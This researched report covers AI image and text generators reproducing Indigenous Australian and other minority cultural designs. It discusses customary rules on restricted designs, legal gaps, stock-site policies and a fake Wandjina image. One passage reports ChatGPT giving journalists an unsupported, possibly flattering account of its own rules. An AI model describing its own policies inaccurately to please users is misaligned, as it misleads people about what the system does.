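# AI-generated art, stories and symbols from Indigenous and minority cultures: appropriation, misrepresentation and the responses to them

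## What communities claim in their art and stories, and how AI models reproduce them

Image generators are AI models that produce pictures from a written description, called a prompt, and language models produce text, including stories, in the same way. A user who types "Aboriginal dot painting" or "Native American legend" gets a result within seconds, without any Aboriginal or Native American person taking part. The radio programme Native America Calling, in *The growing AI appropriation threat* (2026), described social media feeds full of AI images and videos with "vaguely Native" features, often from anonymous accounts, which attract hundreds of thousands of admirers. Many of the peoples whose cultures these pictures imitate object to them. Their objections are hard to understand without knowing something about how the models work and what a design or story can be to the people it comes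 from.

International lawyers call these designs, stories, songs, dances and ceremonies traditional cultural expressions, meaning the forms in which a community's inherited culture appears. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright, patents and trademarks, explains in *Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Traditional Cultural Expressions* (2020) that "traditional" refers to a link with a living community rather than to age, so a new painting can qualify.

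Australia has a broader term, Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), for all the heritage that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples claim the right to control. *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property rights*, from the Australian government's Office for the Arts, lists knowledge, language, dance, symbols, art, medicines, bush foods, sacred sites and songlines (the routes of ancestral beings across the land). Copyright covers very little of what is on that list.

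### Who may paint a waterhole

In 1986 Banduk Marika, an artist from Yirrkala in the far north of Australia, made a linocut of a sand goanna at a sacred waterhole. Australian law treats her as the print's author, but Marika said the image belonged to her clan, the Rirratjingu, one of the Yolŋu clans of Arnhem Land. Her account comes from *Minding Culture* (2003), a set of case studies that Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, wrote for WIPO.

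The waterhole lies at Yalangbara, which the clan's creation ancestors, the Djangkawu, visited on their journey across Arnhem Land. The Djangkawu gave the land to the Rirratjingu on condition that the clan keep performing the ceremonies and making the paintings that commemorate these ancestors. The right to paint the place therefore comes with a share in owning it, and painting it is partly a duty.

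As a member of the clan, Marika had the right to depict the image, and the clan's senior man, Mawalan Marika, had also given her permission. The goanna belongs to a larger story that she could not tell the public, and some of the knowledge about Yalangbara is closed to women altogether. Janke also discusses another artist's bark painting, which has an "outside" story for everyone and an "inside" story that the artist could not disclose to women and children. These are examples of restricted designs, meaning designs, figures or stories that only certain people may make, show or tell under the community's own law.

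Custodians have the authority to look after designs and stories and decide on their use, and they are not always members of the clan that owns them. Yolŋu law gives each estate guardians, the *djungayi*, as well as owners. Djardie Ashley, an artist who held this role for another Arnhem Land people, the Ganalbingu, told the Federal Court of Australia in the 1990s that outsiders translate the word as "manager" or sometimes "policeman". The guardian makes sure that the owners treat the land, and the paintings that go with it, according to law. He may also make those paintings himself. The Kluge-Ruhe Aboriginal Art Collection describes a 1935 painting in which Woŋgu Munuŋgurr used designs from the other half of Yolŋu society, on authority that came to him through his mother. Being Aboriginal, or even Yolŋu, is not enough to entitle someone to paint a particular subject. Colin Golvan, barrister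 for the Ganalbingu artist John Bulun Bulun, recalls in *Meeting at the Waterhole* that magpie geese were everywhere in central Arnhem Land, but only Bulun Bulun had authority to put one in an artwork.

How a work is used matters as much as who uses it. According to the Ganalbingu evidence, Bulun Bulun could probably let a publisher print his waterhole painting in an art book without asking anyone, but mass production on fabric needed the agreement of every traditional owner. Marika had likewise allowed her print to appear in a book and a teaching portfolio, but a company then had it woven into carpets for people to walk on. Under Yolŋu law, the artist is responsible for such misuse even if she did not know about it, and Marika kept the matter from her clan while she started legal action. Possible penalties included exclusion from ceremonies, payment, and loss of the right to paint that story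 or any other.

Small details carry meaning too. The National Museum of Australia quotes Jimmy Barrmula Yunupingu, a grandson of the Marika family, as saying that four lines in the clan's designs mean Yalangbara, on the east side of the peninsula, while three lines mean Gulururnga, on the west, which a different branch of the family claims. The families treat these patterns, which look the same to an outsider, somewhat like title deeds.

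Yolŋu rules are strict, and they are well documented partly because artists have had to explain them in court. Rules differ among peoples, and many stories are open to everyone. Janke notes that even within Aboriginal law, a work about a public story may carry fewer restrictions than one about a creation story.

### Four complaints

People who object to AI-made culture usually raise several problems at once. In an interview for SBS's *How will AI affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander culture?*, Janke raises at least four, and each calls for a different remedy.

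One complaint is misrepresentation, which here means any depiction that is false to a culture, whether through error, stereotype, omission or the mixing of distinct peoples. Better information would resolve this complaint. Janke gives the example of the prompt "Wiradjuri art". The Wiradjuri are a people of New South Wales, but dot painting comes from the distant Central and Western Desert, so a dotted picture under the Wiradjuri name misinforms the buyer.

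Communities also object to the use of their culture without consent, even when the resulting image is accurate. Indigenous peoples ask for free, prior and informed consent, which means that a community agrees without pressure, before the use begins, and knowing what the use involves. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports their claim to control their cultural expressions. In *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (2026), Janke treats the protocols for asking permission as part of the work of writing, a part that AI output compromises.

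Communities also claim a share of the money made from their art and stories. The carpet importer offered the artists about A$14 per carpet and sold each one for between A$500 and A$4,000. The loss from an AI generator is harder to see because it consists largely of commissions that artists never receive. The remedy is benefit sharing, which returns part of the gain to the community, in cash or otherwise. WIPO suggests that it may suit cases where exclusive control would go too far.

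Of the complaints communities make, breach of a restriction is the hardest to remedy with money. If a design is restricted to initiated people, paying a royalty does not lift the restriction, and neither does permission from a clan member who lacks the authority to give it.

People often use "cultural appropriation" for all of these problems. In its narrower sense, it means outsiders using a culture's expressions without permission or against the culture's rules, and philosophers dispute whether and why that is wrong. An accurate image can be appropriation in this sense, as with the carpet that directly copied Marika's print without authorisation. An authorised image can also be inaccurate. Suppose the Rirratjingu clan approves a poster of Yalangbara, but the printer's software changes four lines to three. The poster would then indicate the wrong side of the peninsula. Janke says a reproduction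 should be "accurate in every respect" and have the full permission of the artist and community.

Correcting misrepresentation can make appropriation worse. Training a model on more and better pictures of clan designs should make its output more accurate, but it would also make the model better at producing designs that nobody outside the clan may make.

### How a model learns what a culture looks like

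An AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, or weights, that start as random values. Modern systems have billions of them. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes how developers train a model. They run examples through the function, measure how far the result is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous collection of examples, the training data. The aim is for the model to learn patterns that apply to new cases instead of storing the examples.

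For an image generator the examples are pictures with captions, mostly from the web. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn by repairing damage. A program takes a captioned picture and adds random speckle, or noise, to it. The network receives the spoiled picture and the caption and has to estimate the noise. Training lowers the squared error

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

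where $\varepsilon$ is the noise that the program really added, $x_t$ the spoiled picture, $t$ the degree of spoiling, $c$ the caption, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate with its current weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in the place of the caption.

That formula rewards the network for matching the pictures that carried the caption, whether or not they represent a people truthfully, and it gives a souvenir shop's caption as much weight as a custodian's. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that tourists took about 47 percent of the photographs from under-represented countries in one large collection. At each step of making an image, many generators also produce one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference. This strengthens whatever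 sets the label apart from pictures in general.

When an image model has been trained on few examples of something, it produces something more common instead. Rege and colleagues asked image generators for banku, a dumpling from Ghana. The name alone produced a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also included the word "dumpling", and Ghanaian viewers judged the result to be a generic dumpling rather than banku. Because the picture looked plausible, an outsider would be unlikely to notice the error.

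Generators have improved considerably since those tests, but naming a culture in a prompt can still steer them toward stock imagery. *Beyond Bias* (2026) reports workshops in which prompts for "Indian art" tended to produce saturated colours and spiritual symbols, and requests for particular regional embroideries produced general craft imagery. The language of a prompt can have a similar effect. *SoS* (2026) found trees in more than 68 percent of the images that one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made from prompts in Finnish.

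Some systems add stereotypes to the prompt before the image generator starts. In a step called prompt revision, a language model automatically rewrites the user's request and passes the new version to the generator. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) includes several rewrites from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The revised prompt for a pallanguzhi, a South Indian game board, added a rustic table, a brass lamp, "traditional Indian decor" and an air of nostalgia.

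Language models learn from text by a similar routine. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next one more probable. To write a story, the model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the passage, and repeats. Here too, what counts as likely depends on the training text, whoever wrote it.

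Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, could check this link directly because they studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They had it complete sentences of the form "My neighbor is [culture]. She is probably wearing", 300 times for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the training text for documents that linked each garment to each culture. They counted a garment as memorised for a culture if the documents linked it far more strongly to that culture than to others.

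The model had memorised at least one garment for only 45 of the 110 cultures. Items that it gave to at least half of all cultures, such as jeans and shirts, made up 91 percent of its clothing answers. It also gave one culture's garments to another, for example by putting Koreans in kimonos, which it had learned as Japanese. The garments it misplaced tended to come from the cultures with the most text about them. This is one small model, well behind current ones, and the researchers identified cultures by country and nationality. But far less text is written about a single clan than about a country, so the problem should be worse for clans.

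The same training lets a model imitate a style without copying any one work. The model mostly keeps features that many pictures share, such as a palette, a way of filling space or a kind of line. Siahaan (2026), in *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles*, used this deliberately to generate new motifs in the style of *ulos*, the woven cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. He trained two existing image generators further on captioned *ulos* motifs and had traditional weavers assess the results. A style can also be copied through a written description. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes how someone can have one AI model describe an artist's picture and then give the description to an image generator, which produces a picture in a similar style without receiving the original.

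Models sometimes memorise individual works and reproduce them nearly whole. According to earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, this happens more in larger language models and with passages that occur many times in the training text. Such an output is a copy in the ordinary legal sense, but most outputs are not, and copyright is harder to apply to them.

### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright gives the author of a work control over copies of it for a limited time. It did help Marika, since the carpet makers had taken her print from the teaching portfolio and a court could lay the two side by side. Now suppose that a company had instead asked an image generator for goannas at a sacred waterhole in Arnhem Land style. There might be no print to lay beside the result. Copyright protects works and not styles, a point that the U.S. Copyright Office accepts, National Law Review reports,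 even though it thinks that stylistically similar AI output can damage an artist's market. (Whether developers may copy pictures for training in the first place is a separate dispute, with dozens of lawsuits pending in the United States when the Office wrote in 2025.)

Copyright law also requires an identifiable author and a fixed form. A design passed down through generations has no single author, and Janke points out that stories passed on by word of mouth often have no protection in countries with English-style law. Copyright expires as well. In Australia it now lasts for seventy years after the author's death (fifty when Janke wrote), after which the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it. Indigenous peoples reject public domain status for their heritage, much of which has never been under copyright.

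Copyright in a new version of an old design protects only what the artist has added. Marika's copyright covered her linocut but not the clan pattern in it, the part the Rirratjingu care about most.

Under the Australian Copyright Act, the author owns the copyright, not the clan as such. The Federal Court of Australia said in 1998 that this rule "effectively precludes any notion of group ownership". Joint authors can share a copyright, but each must put skill and labour into making the work itself, so elders who supply the story and permit the painting do not qualify. Moral rights, which let an author demand credit and object to degrading treatment of a work, also belong to individuals.

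AI adds a further gap in legal protection. The law firm Terri Janke and Company warns that an AI-generated picture may have no copyright, in which case the Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) in it is unprotected too. Without copyright, if one company generated a picture containing a clan's ICIP, the clan could not stop a second company from copying it.

Giving communities exclusive rights would fill some of these gaps, but not everyone supports doing so. WIPO notes concerns that such rights could stifle innovation, shrink the public domain and be difficult to administer. Artists have always borrowed, and copyright law leaves room for it. These concerns seem strongest when a community claims a whole style. Many desert communities paint with dots, for example, so it is unclear who would own a right over them. The concerns are weaker for a claim to the waterhole at Yalangbara,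 where the clan can name the owners and the guardians.

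## AI-generated "Aboriginal art" on stock-image and shopping sites

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures for uses such as web pages, brochures and book covers. In March 2025 the National Indigenous Times, an Australian newspaper, looked at images labelled with terms such as "Indigenous Australians" on Adobe Stock, a large site run by the software company Adobe. Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, reported numerous AI-generated pictures of people, many of whom did not resemble Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Some of the children looked South-East Asian, and one man wore a headband of Native American design. The marks painted on faces and bodies had no meaning for any clan. Several descriptions used "Aborigine", a word that is outdated and offensive in Australia. The site also sold AI-generated "Aboriginal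 artwork".

The painted marks are a more serious error than an outsider might think. In *The problem with AI generated images*, written for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, Okely explains that body designs are unique to each language group and hold sacred knowledge. Strict rules govern them, as with Yolŋu paintings. In *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*, McMullan and Stasiuk (2025) attribute such errors partly to training data. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular place and people, but training images are not necessarily labelled by group. The two Murdoch University lecturers saw one generator put a traditional Papuan headdress on an elderly Aboriginal man.

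Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, told the newspaper that the generated artworks were "taking money away from real artists". Hannah McGlade, a Noongar human rights expert, said people should boycott Adobe if it did not fix the problem. Adobe responded with a statement about its Reconciliation Action Plan, a public list of what a company intends to do for Indigenous Australians. Adobe also said that content on the site reflects its contributors' creative vision and "should not be interpreted as factual".

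That last point seems inconsistent with how customers use stock pictures. The news site Crikey, which had investigated the same trade earlier, found that a government-funded mining skills body had used a stock picture of a nonexistent woman to publicise its work on making Indigenous women more visible.

Outside contributors upload pictures to Adobe Stock and earn money from each sale, and they can use any company's generator. Adobe's statement points to this, which its critics partly missed when they asked how Adobe had trained its models and whether it had consulted custodians before producing the images. Knowing what Adobe trained on would not show where these pictures came from, but Adobe is responsible for what it agrees to sell.

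### What the sites allow

Adobe updated its rules for contributors in June and September 2026. Its *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to label AI images and forbid them from putting the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in their prompts. Its *Intellectual property guidelines* tell them to avoid AI content that mimics the style of known artists or brands. Its *Account and submission guidelines* ban culturally insensitive terms, which ought to cover "Aborigine".

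Most of these rules protect an identifiable person or company. They stop a contributor from imitating a particular living painter, but a prompt for an "Aboriginal dot painting" names nobody. Adobe also tells contributors not to mimic well-known "visual styles", and it could apply that rule to dot painting. Its *Third-party rights guidelines* have two sentences on culture itself, which require only that contributors follow applicable laws. That adds little in Australia, where most imitation is legal. The *Generative AI photo submission guidelines* do require accuracy, but Adobe's examples are anatomy, lighting and proportions, not cultural details such as clan markings.

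AI image generation also removes a consent step. A photographer who uploads a picture of a real Aboriginal child needs a release signed by a parent or guardian, but a contributor who generates an image of a child not based on anyone real instead ticks a box marked "People and Property are fictional".

Adobe could be stricter, as its competitor Getty Images already is. Under its 2022 guidance, Getty accepts only authentic artwork by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists, with a release from the artist, and reminds contributors that a clan may own a work collectively. Redbubble, which prints designs on products such as T-shirts and phone cases to order, also goes further than Adobe on paper. In its *Australian Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Art Policy*, it tells users to get permission from the relevant community before uploading its ICIP, and promises to remove work that misappropriates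 it. Redbubble recognises that even goods with just the general look of Indigenous art can be misappropriation, but it encourages people to flag them, which leaves much of the searching to the communities. eBay also bars unauthorised use of ICIP, and told Crikey that the rule applies however an artwork was created. Crikey had nonetheless found phone cases with AI-generated "Aboriginal Art" for sale there.

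Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade goods, has changed its AI rules. At the time of Crikey's investigation, Etsy's ban on falsely presenting goods as Indigenous-made applied only in North America, where the US Indian Arts and Crafts Act prohibits such claims, and anyone could sell "Indigenous-style" products. *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the changes Etsy announced on 22 October 2026. Every listing needs an unaltered photograph of the actual item. Etsy no longer allows listings generated by bots without human involvement, or AI-made patterns and recipes. Sellers must still disclose when they have used AI to create an item.

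Etsy's rules would still allow a generated dot painting if the seller printed it, photographed the print on a real wall and disclosed the AI. Etsy treats patterns differently because a buyer might spend hours on one before finding that it does not work, whereas someone who buys a picture gets what was shown. The rules are meant to protect buyers and mostly do not address harm to anyone else. They will also be hard to enforce. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor quoted in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026), points out that it is costly to determine how someone created a product or image.

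A month later, Etsy backed down in a separate dispute over AI, after sellers revolted against a clause on AI training in its terms of use. *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company promised not to train AI that could copy their work. Some sellers had already left, according to *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026). The sellers had leverage because they could withdraw listings that Etsy needs, which a clan that finds its designs in a stranger's shop cannot do.

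### ABC's test of ChatGPT and Midjourney

ABC News' *Calls to protect Indigenous intellectual property from AI 'cultural theft'* (2025) describes how journalists at Australia's public broadcaster opened a free ChatGPT account in August 2025 and typed "Create an Aboriginal Dreamtime story artwork about Ngunnawal country". The Dreamtime is an English name for the era in which ancestral beings shaped the land, and the Ngunnawal are a people of the Canberra region. ChatGPT produced a dot painting of two goannas in less than a minute. Jude Barlow, a Ngunnawal elder, said that none of her people's artwork is dot painting.

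ChatGPT's reply had included a plan to stay in a "safe zone" of "respectful, generic dot-painting symbolism". This looks like a safeguard against reproducing restricted designs, and it may have worked. But generic dots misrepresent a people who do not paint with them, which is another of the communities' complaints.

The journalists then asked for a Dreamtime story to go with the picture. The reply again included a statement that ChatGPT had avoided "sacred or community-specific knowledge". The story's two goannas were called Buru and Yarra, which Barlow translated as "kangaroo" and "goodbye". The Ngunnawal have had to painstakingly reconstruct their vocabulary because Australian governments damaged the language when they took Aboriginal children from their families. Few people can recognise a mistake like this, so a popular chatbot could spread it widely. Barlow objected to the use of the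 words as well as the error, because nobody had asked the community.

The team had ChatGPT write a prompt for the image generator Midjourney, requesting a "Central Australian Aboriginal dot painting" with songlines, ochres, an "authentic Indigenous art style" and "museum-quality" finish. Midjourney produced the pictures without warning. Birrunga, a Wiradyuri artist who founded a gallery in Brisbane, agreed that they "look like Central Desert works", but said they lacked the story that a real work has and were decoration for someone with matching curtains. Here the style fit the region in the prompt. Better training data might have prevented the Ngunnawal mistake, but it would not have addressed Birrunga's objection.

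Terri Janke, the lawyer whose account of Yolŋu art law appears above, told ABC News that selling such pictures is cultural theft, though the pictures probably don't infringe copyright. She expects AI to make existing infringements more common. She thinks First Nations people should first decide who reproduces their culture, and that the developers have skipped this step.

ABC also asked ChatGPT about its own rules. It answered that it followed the research ethics guidelines of AIATSIS, Australia's national institute for Indigenous studies, and that it could find no public evidence of OpenAI consulting Aboriginal groups on its policies. Neither answer is good evidence about OpenAI, because a language model can generate a plausible description of its rules whether or not it is true. Janke suspected that ChatGPT was telling the journalists what they wanted to hear. Barlow argued that the guidelines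 require engagement with the people concerned, and that none had taken place over her language. Her argument is better because it does not depend on knowing anything about the company.

The test shows that both tools readily made these things in August 2025, but it consisted of too few requests to show how often they get a people's art wrong. OpenAI has released several newer models since.

### Fakes before AI

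Fake Aboriginal art was a large business long before AI image generators existed. The most thorough measurements are in *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visual arts and crafts* (2022), a study by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body. Its main category is "non-Indigenous authored" products, which non-Indigenous people make in an Indigenous style without a licence or similar agreement with an Indigenous artist.

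| What the Productivity Commission measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Total sales of Indigenous art and crafts in 2019–20, including fakes | At least A$250 million |
| Spending on non-Indigenous authored souvenirs in 2019–20 | Up to A$54 million, more than half of all spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs |
| Non-Indigenous authored share of Indigenous-style consumer products | Up to 75%, from a sample of over 850 online listings |
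| Non-Indigenous authored share of Indigenous-style pictures on a major stock-image site | Over 80% |
| Share of sampled listings on a large print-on-demand site that were non-Indigenous authored or potential copyright infringements | About 60% |
| Income of Indigenous artists from visual arts | About A$41 million, among 19,000 people |

The Commission's 75 percent figure covers listings for consumer products such as keyrings, magnets and bags, but it is often misquoted. ABC News, for example, gives it as a share of Indigenous-style "art". The Commission says fakes are less common among original artworks, partly because galleries need to protect their reputations. When the study came out, the Aboriginal Art Directory complained that news coverage was blurring this difference and harming the community art centres that sell real canvases and bark paintings.

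The sales figures also date from 2019–20, before image generators became widespread, and nobody seems to have since measured what AI has added. ChannelNews, a trade publication, got 358,852 results when it searched Adobe Stock for "aboriginal art", but that count does not separate AI images from the rest. The nearest survey concerns music. Luo reports in *AI risks Indigenous cultural appropriation* that 89 percent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander songwriters feared cultural appropriation through AI, but this measures worry rather than lost sales.

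Repeating the Commission's survey might not reveal much, because if outsiders had already made more than 80 percent of the Indigenous-style pictures on a stock site, AI could not raise that share much. But AI could greatly increase the number of pictures and make each one cheaper. ChannelNews found one Adobe contributor, apparently not an Indigenous Australian, with 82 pages of about 100 works each, including some that looked like Indigenous designs.

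AI may also weaken artists' legal recourse against imitations. The Commission judged about 15 percent of the Indigenous-style images on the print-on-demand site to be probable copyright infringements, and artists can sue when someone copies their work. If sellers generated similar pictures instead of copying, artists would lose the same sales and also their legal claim, yet the fall in infringements would look like progress.

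The older fakes probably influence the new ones too. Shutterstock, another stock-image site, sells pictures that users make with its own generator, which according to Crikey was trained on Shutterstock's images. If that library resembles the one the Commission sampled, outsiders made most of the "Aboriginal art" in the training data.

### One picture, from prompt to web page

Crikey found an Adobe Stock picture titled "An illustration based on aboriginal style of dot painting. AI Generative Art" in a graphic on a web page about a panel discussion at the University of Western Australia. The discussion was about the referendum on the Voice to Parliament, a proposed body through which Indigenous Australians would have advised the government.

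The contributor needed only a generator, a prompt and an Adobe account. Every licence sold earns money for the contributor and Adobe, and the generator's owner may have collected a subscription fee, but no Aboriginal person was paid. ChannelNews found Adobe Stock charging around $88 for the rights to AI pictures of this kind, while small AI art sites were selling apparently similar work for about $2. It suspected copying but could not tell who had copied whom.

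The picture's title gives its origin, so whoever licensed it for the web page was not deceived. But visitors to the page saw a dot painting next to an announcement about Indigenous political representation, and many would have assumed that an Aboriginal artist had painted it. Nothing ensures that the label Adobe shows its customers is also shown to the people who see the picture on a customer's site.

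The artist who might have got a commission never learns that an AI-generated picture was used instead. Anthony Wallis, who runs the Aboriginal Artists Agency, told Crikey that much of his work comes after companies or institutions have used a picture without permission. He can then pursue them for the artist, but he has no artist to represent when the picture is AI-generated.

Several parties could have prevented this sale. The generator's developer could have added a warning or declined the prompt. Adobe could have refused the picture, as Getty's guidance would require. The people who made the web page could have hired an artist, as the law firm HopgoodGanim (2024) recommends in a guide that advises businesses against using stock or AI images. Adobe has the most power, because one change to its rules would affect every contributor and customer. The authorities could do very little, because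 Australian consumer law applies when a seller falsely presents a product as authentic, and this title made clear that the picture was not.

### The "inspired by" defence

The Cowra Guardian, a local newspaper in New South Wales, found two AI art sites sharing free images with descriptions such as "masterpiece AI work inspired by Songlines". A seller using such wording could argue that nobody has claimed an Aboriginal person made the picture, and that customers get what they want, a cheap decoration in a style they like. The Productivity Commission accepts part of this argument. It says that imitations widen the choice of products and that some buyers may value the lower price whether or not the work is authentic.

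Some buyers may be deceived. Crikey found an AI-generated print on Etsy for $3.43 with the phrase "Aboriginal Art" three times in its title. The seller's disclaimer, "I do not claim that they are anatomically or biologically correct", did not tell buyers who made the print. The Commission found that descriptions such as "Aboriginal designs" can mislead buyers even when they are legal. Price is not a reliable guide either, since real and imitation magnets cost about the same. In surveys, many buyers said they would pay more for authentic work once they knew the difference. Sellers presumably mention songlines because the connection to Aboriginal culture helps sell the picture.

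The Commission recommended compulsory disclosure for these products and a new cultural rights law, which the government has begun to develop. Clear labels would deal with the deception but not with artists' other objections. Amy Allerton, a Gumbaynggirr and Bundjalung artist who runs a gallery, told Crikey that giving non-Indigenous people the tools to make art based on her culture is "a big no-no". Imajen Peihopa, a Wiradjuri and Ngunnawal artist, called the pictures "an empty vessel with no story behind them" in the Cowra Guardian. She was also worried about people in remote areas who make a living from their art. They could still lose customers to cheap prints that are clearly labelled.

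Songlines belong to particular peoples, so a seller who used one had someone to ask, though the seller might deny this because so many communities paint with dots. A seller who can't say which songline inspired a picture probably wasn't inspired by one.

An AI label does not show whether a picture is a fake, however. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist at the University of Melbourne, shares the artists' concerns about exploitation, but he told the same newspaper that generative AI may also help First Nations artists to make creative and moving work. The technology could be useful to those who have a disability or already work digitally. ABC News could not establish how many of the AI pictures on Etsy and Adobe Stock had Indigenous makers. A ban on all AI images would exclude Indigenous artists who use the technology, while the AI labels that Adobe and Etsy require do not show who made a picture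 or whether any community agreed to it.

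## A fabricated Wandjina rock painting and other restricted designs

In August 2025 several history-themed Facebook pages shared a picture of four people at the foot of a sandstone cliff in the Kimberley, a region in the north of Western Australia. On the rock above them was a thin painted figure about six metres high, which the caption called a Wandjina, "painted by Indigenous Australians thousands of years ago". The painting does not exist. Dirga (2025), in *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, a fact check for the news agency Australian Associated Press, found several signs of AI. A person holding a camera had an implausibly long arm, the faces were blurred, and the painted figure seemed to have too many fingers on one side. Chen (2025), in *Experts rubbish Aboriginal 'Wandjina art' image that bears AI signs*, had reached the same conclusion for the news agency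 AFP about a week earlier.

Reverse image searches led only to other social media posts, so the picture's maker and prompt remain unknown. Other people posted the same picture, sometimes flipped left to right, as an ancient discovery in India.

### Who may paint a Wandjina

The Wandjina (also spelled Wanjina) are the creator spirits of three Kimberley peoples, the Worrorra, Ngarinyin and Wunambal, many of whom live at Mowanjum, a community near Derby. The Wandjina made the land, gave people their law and bring the monsoon rains. According to *Wandjina Spirit Images* (McMahon and Fisher, 2015), the spirits ended their journeys by painting themselves onto rock faces and entering nearby waterholes. Each spirit remains in its painting, so the elders regard the painting as the living Wandjina rather than a picture of one, and they have a duty to retouch it. They believe that failing in this duty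 would endanger the cycle of life.

Leah Umbagai, a Worrorra artist interviewed in Japingka Aboriginal Art's *Mowanjum Aboriginal Art*, says that only people from the three groups may paint Wandjina, and that they go through initiation. McMahon and Fisher add that the custodians can authorise someone else. There are also rules about how a Wandjina looks. For example, it has no mouth because the custodians consider the spirits too powerful to show with one.

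Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist at Mowanjum, told Dirga that the Facebook figure "doesn't represent any of our paintings". It lacked the halo around the head that stands for cumulus clouds. Sven Ouzman, a rock art specialist at the University of Western Australia, listed further errors. Wandjina usually have large heads with rays, large eyes, square shoulders and short limbs, often on a white painted background. They can be up to four metres long, but painters typically placed them horizontally, inside rock shelters. Paint on an open cliff would be very unlikely to last for thousands of years.

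The caption also presented the Wandjina as the work of a vanished people. Custodians traditionally repainted the sites about once a decade, according to Japingka Aboriginal Art, and still maintain a few.

Burgu called the misuse of a sacred being disrespectful and upsetting. Ouzman said that misrepresenting a Wandjina "does violence to the being" and to its relationship with its custodians. The generated figure was so unlike a Wandjina that only the caption connected it to Mowanjum. A more accurate picture would not have satisfied Burgu and Ouzman either, because it would have shown a haloed, mouthless figure in a rock shelter, which outsiders are not permitted to make.

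### Stencils, a sculpture and a trade mark

Outsiders were making unauthorised Wandjina long before image generators existed. In 2006, stencilled Wandjina began to appear on walls, bins and overpasses in Perth, far south of the Kimberley. One anonymous artist made all of them, more than 500 in total, according to *Who Paintin' Dis Wandjina?* (2007), the film archive ASO's notes on a documentary about the affair. Residents photographed and mapped the stencils.

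The artist thought that Aboriginal people would like to see "their images on land that was once theirs". But Perth was never the land of the Wandjina's custodians, who explained that even Aboriginal people should not paint their images in another people's country. A Wandjina belongs with songs and language, and the women in the film asked where these were. One feared that the artist's ignorance might have dire consequences for the custodians. The artist eventually agreed to ask permission before using the image again. To have a similar conversation about the Facebook picture, someone would first have to find whoever made it.

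A dispute in Katoomba, a town in the Blue Mountains near Sydney, was more bitter. In 2010 a gallery there put up a sculpture about two metres tall, covered in Wandjina figures by a non-Indigenous artist. The gallery had also exhibited Wandjina paintings, many of them with mouths. Its owner, Vesna Tenodi, said she didn't need the custodians' permission because she communicated directly with the Wandjina. *Safeguarding Cultural Heritage* (Everard, 2011) tells the story from the custodians' side. Everard wrote it as a lawyer at the Arts Law Centre, which helped them.

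The custodians struggled to find a law that applied. Arts Law's *Wandjina* explains that they had no copyright claim because the sculpture did not copy any particular artwork. Mowanjum Arts (2010) complained to Australia's consumer regulator that the gallery was falsely suggesting a link with the three peoples. The regulator could not conclude that Tenodi had claimed to have permission, and observed that she might not need any. The custodians' protests then weakened the argument about a false link, because the more publicly they objected, the less likely people were to think they had approved.

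Opponents of the sculpture finally succeeded through planning law. The sculpture needed approval from the local council, which had to consider its social impact. The council refused in October 2010, after fifteen submissions against it, and a court upheld the decision in June 2011. The sculpture was gone by November, according to Nexus Decode's *Katoomba Kataclysm* (2012).

The custodians' lawyers then registered the word "Wandjina" and a stylised head as trade marks in December 2014, after a three-year process, according to Arts Law's *Protecting The Wandjina*. Trade mark law does not recognise communal ownership, so the owner is the Kimberley Aboriginal Law and Cultural Centre, which represents about 30 language groups, including these three. Arts Law warned that registration protects brands used in commerce and would not, for instance, stop someone from calling a racehorse Wandjina. An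 art coordinator at Mowanjum overstated the protection in 2015 by saying that outsiders could no longer use the word or image without permission.

None of these laws would have been much use against the Facebook picture. It copied no known artwork, the pages do not seem to have been selling anything under the Wandjina name, and the cliff does not exist, so a council could not have refused planning permission. The only remedy was the fact check, which identified the painting as fake but could not address the lack of permission to use the design.

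### Crests, motifs and tattoos

On the Northwest Coast of North America, the style is easier to separate from the restricted designs. Many peoples there share formline, a style named after the line that connects all the parts of a design. Artists use it for many subjects, including crests, which are figures such as a raven or killer whale. Each crest belongs to a particular family, clan or house, whose members inherit the right to display it.

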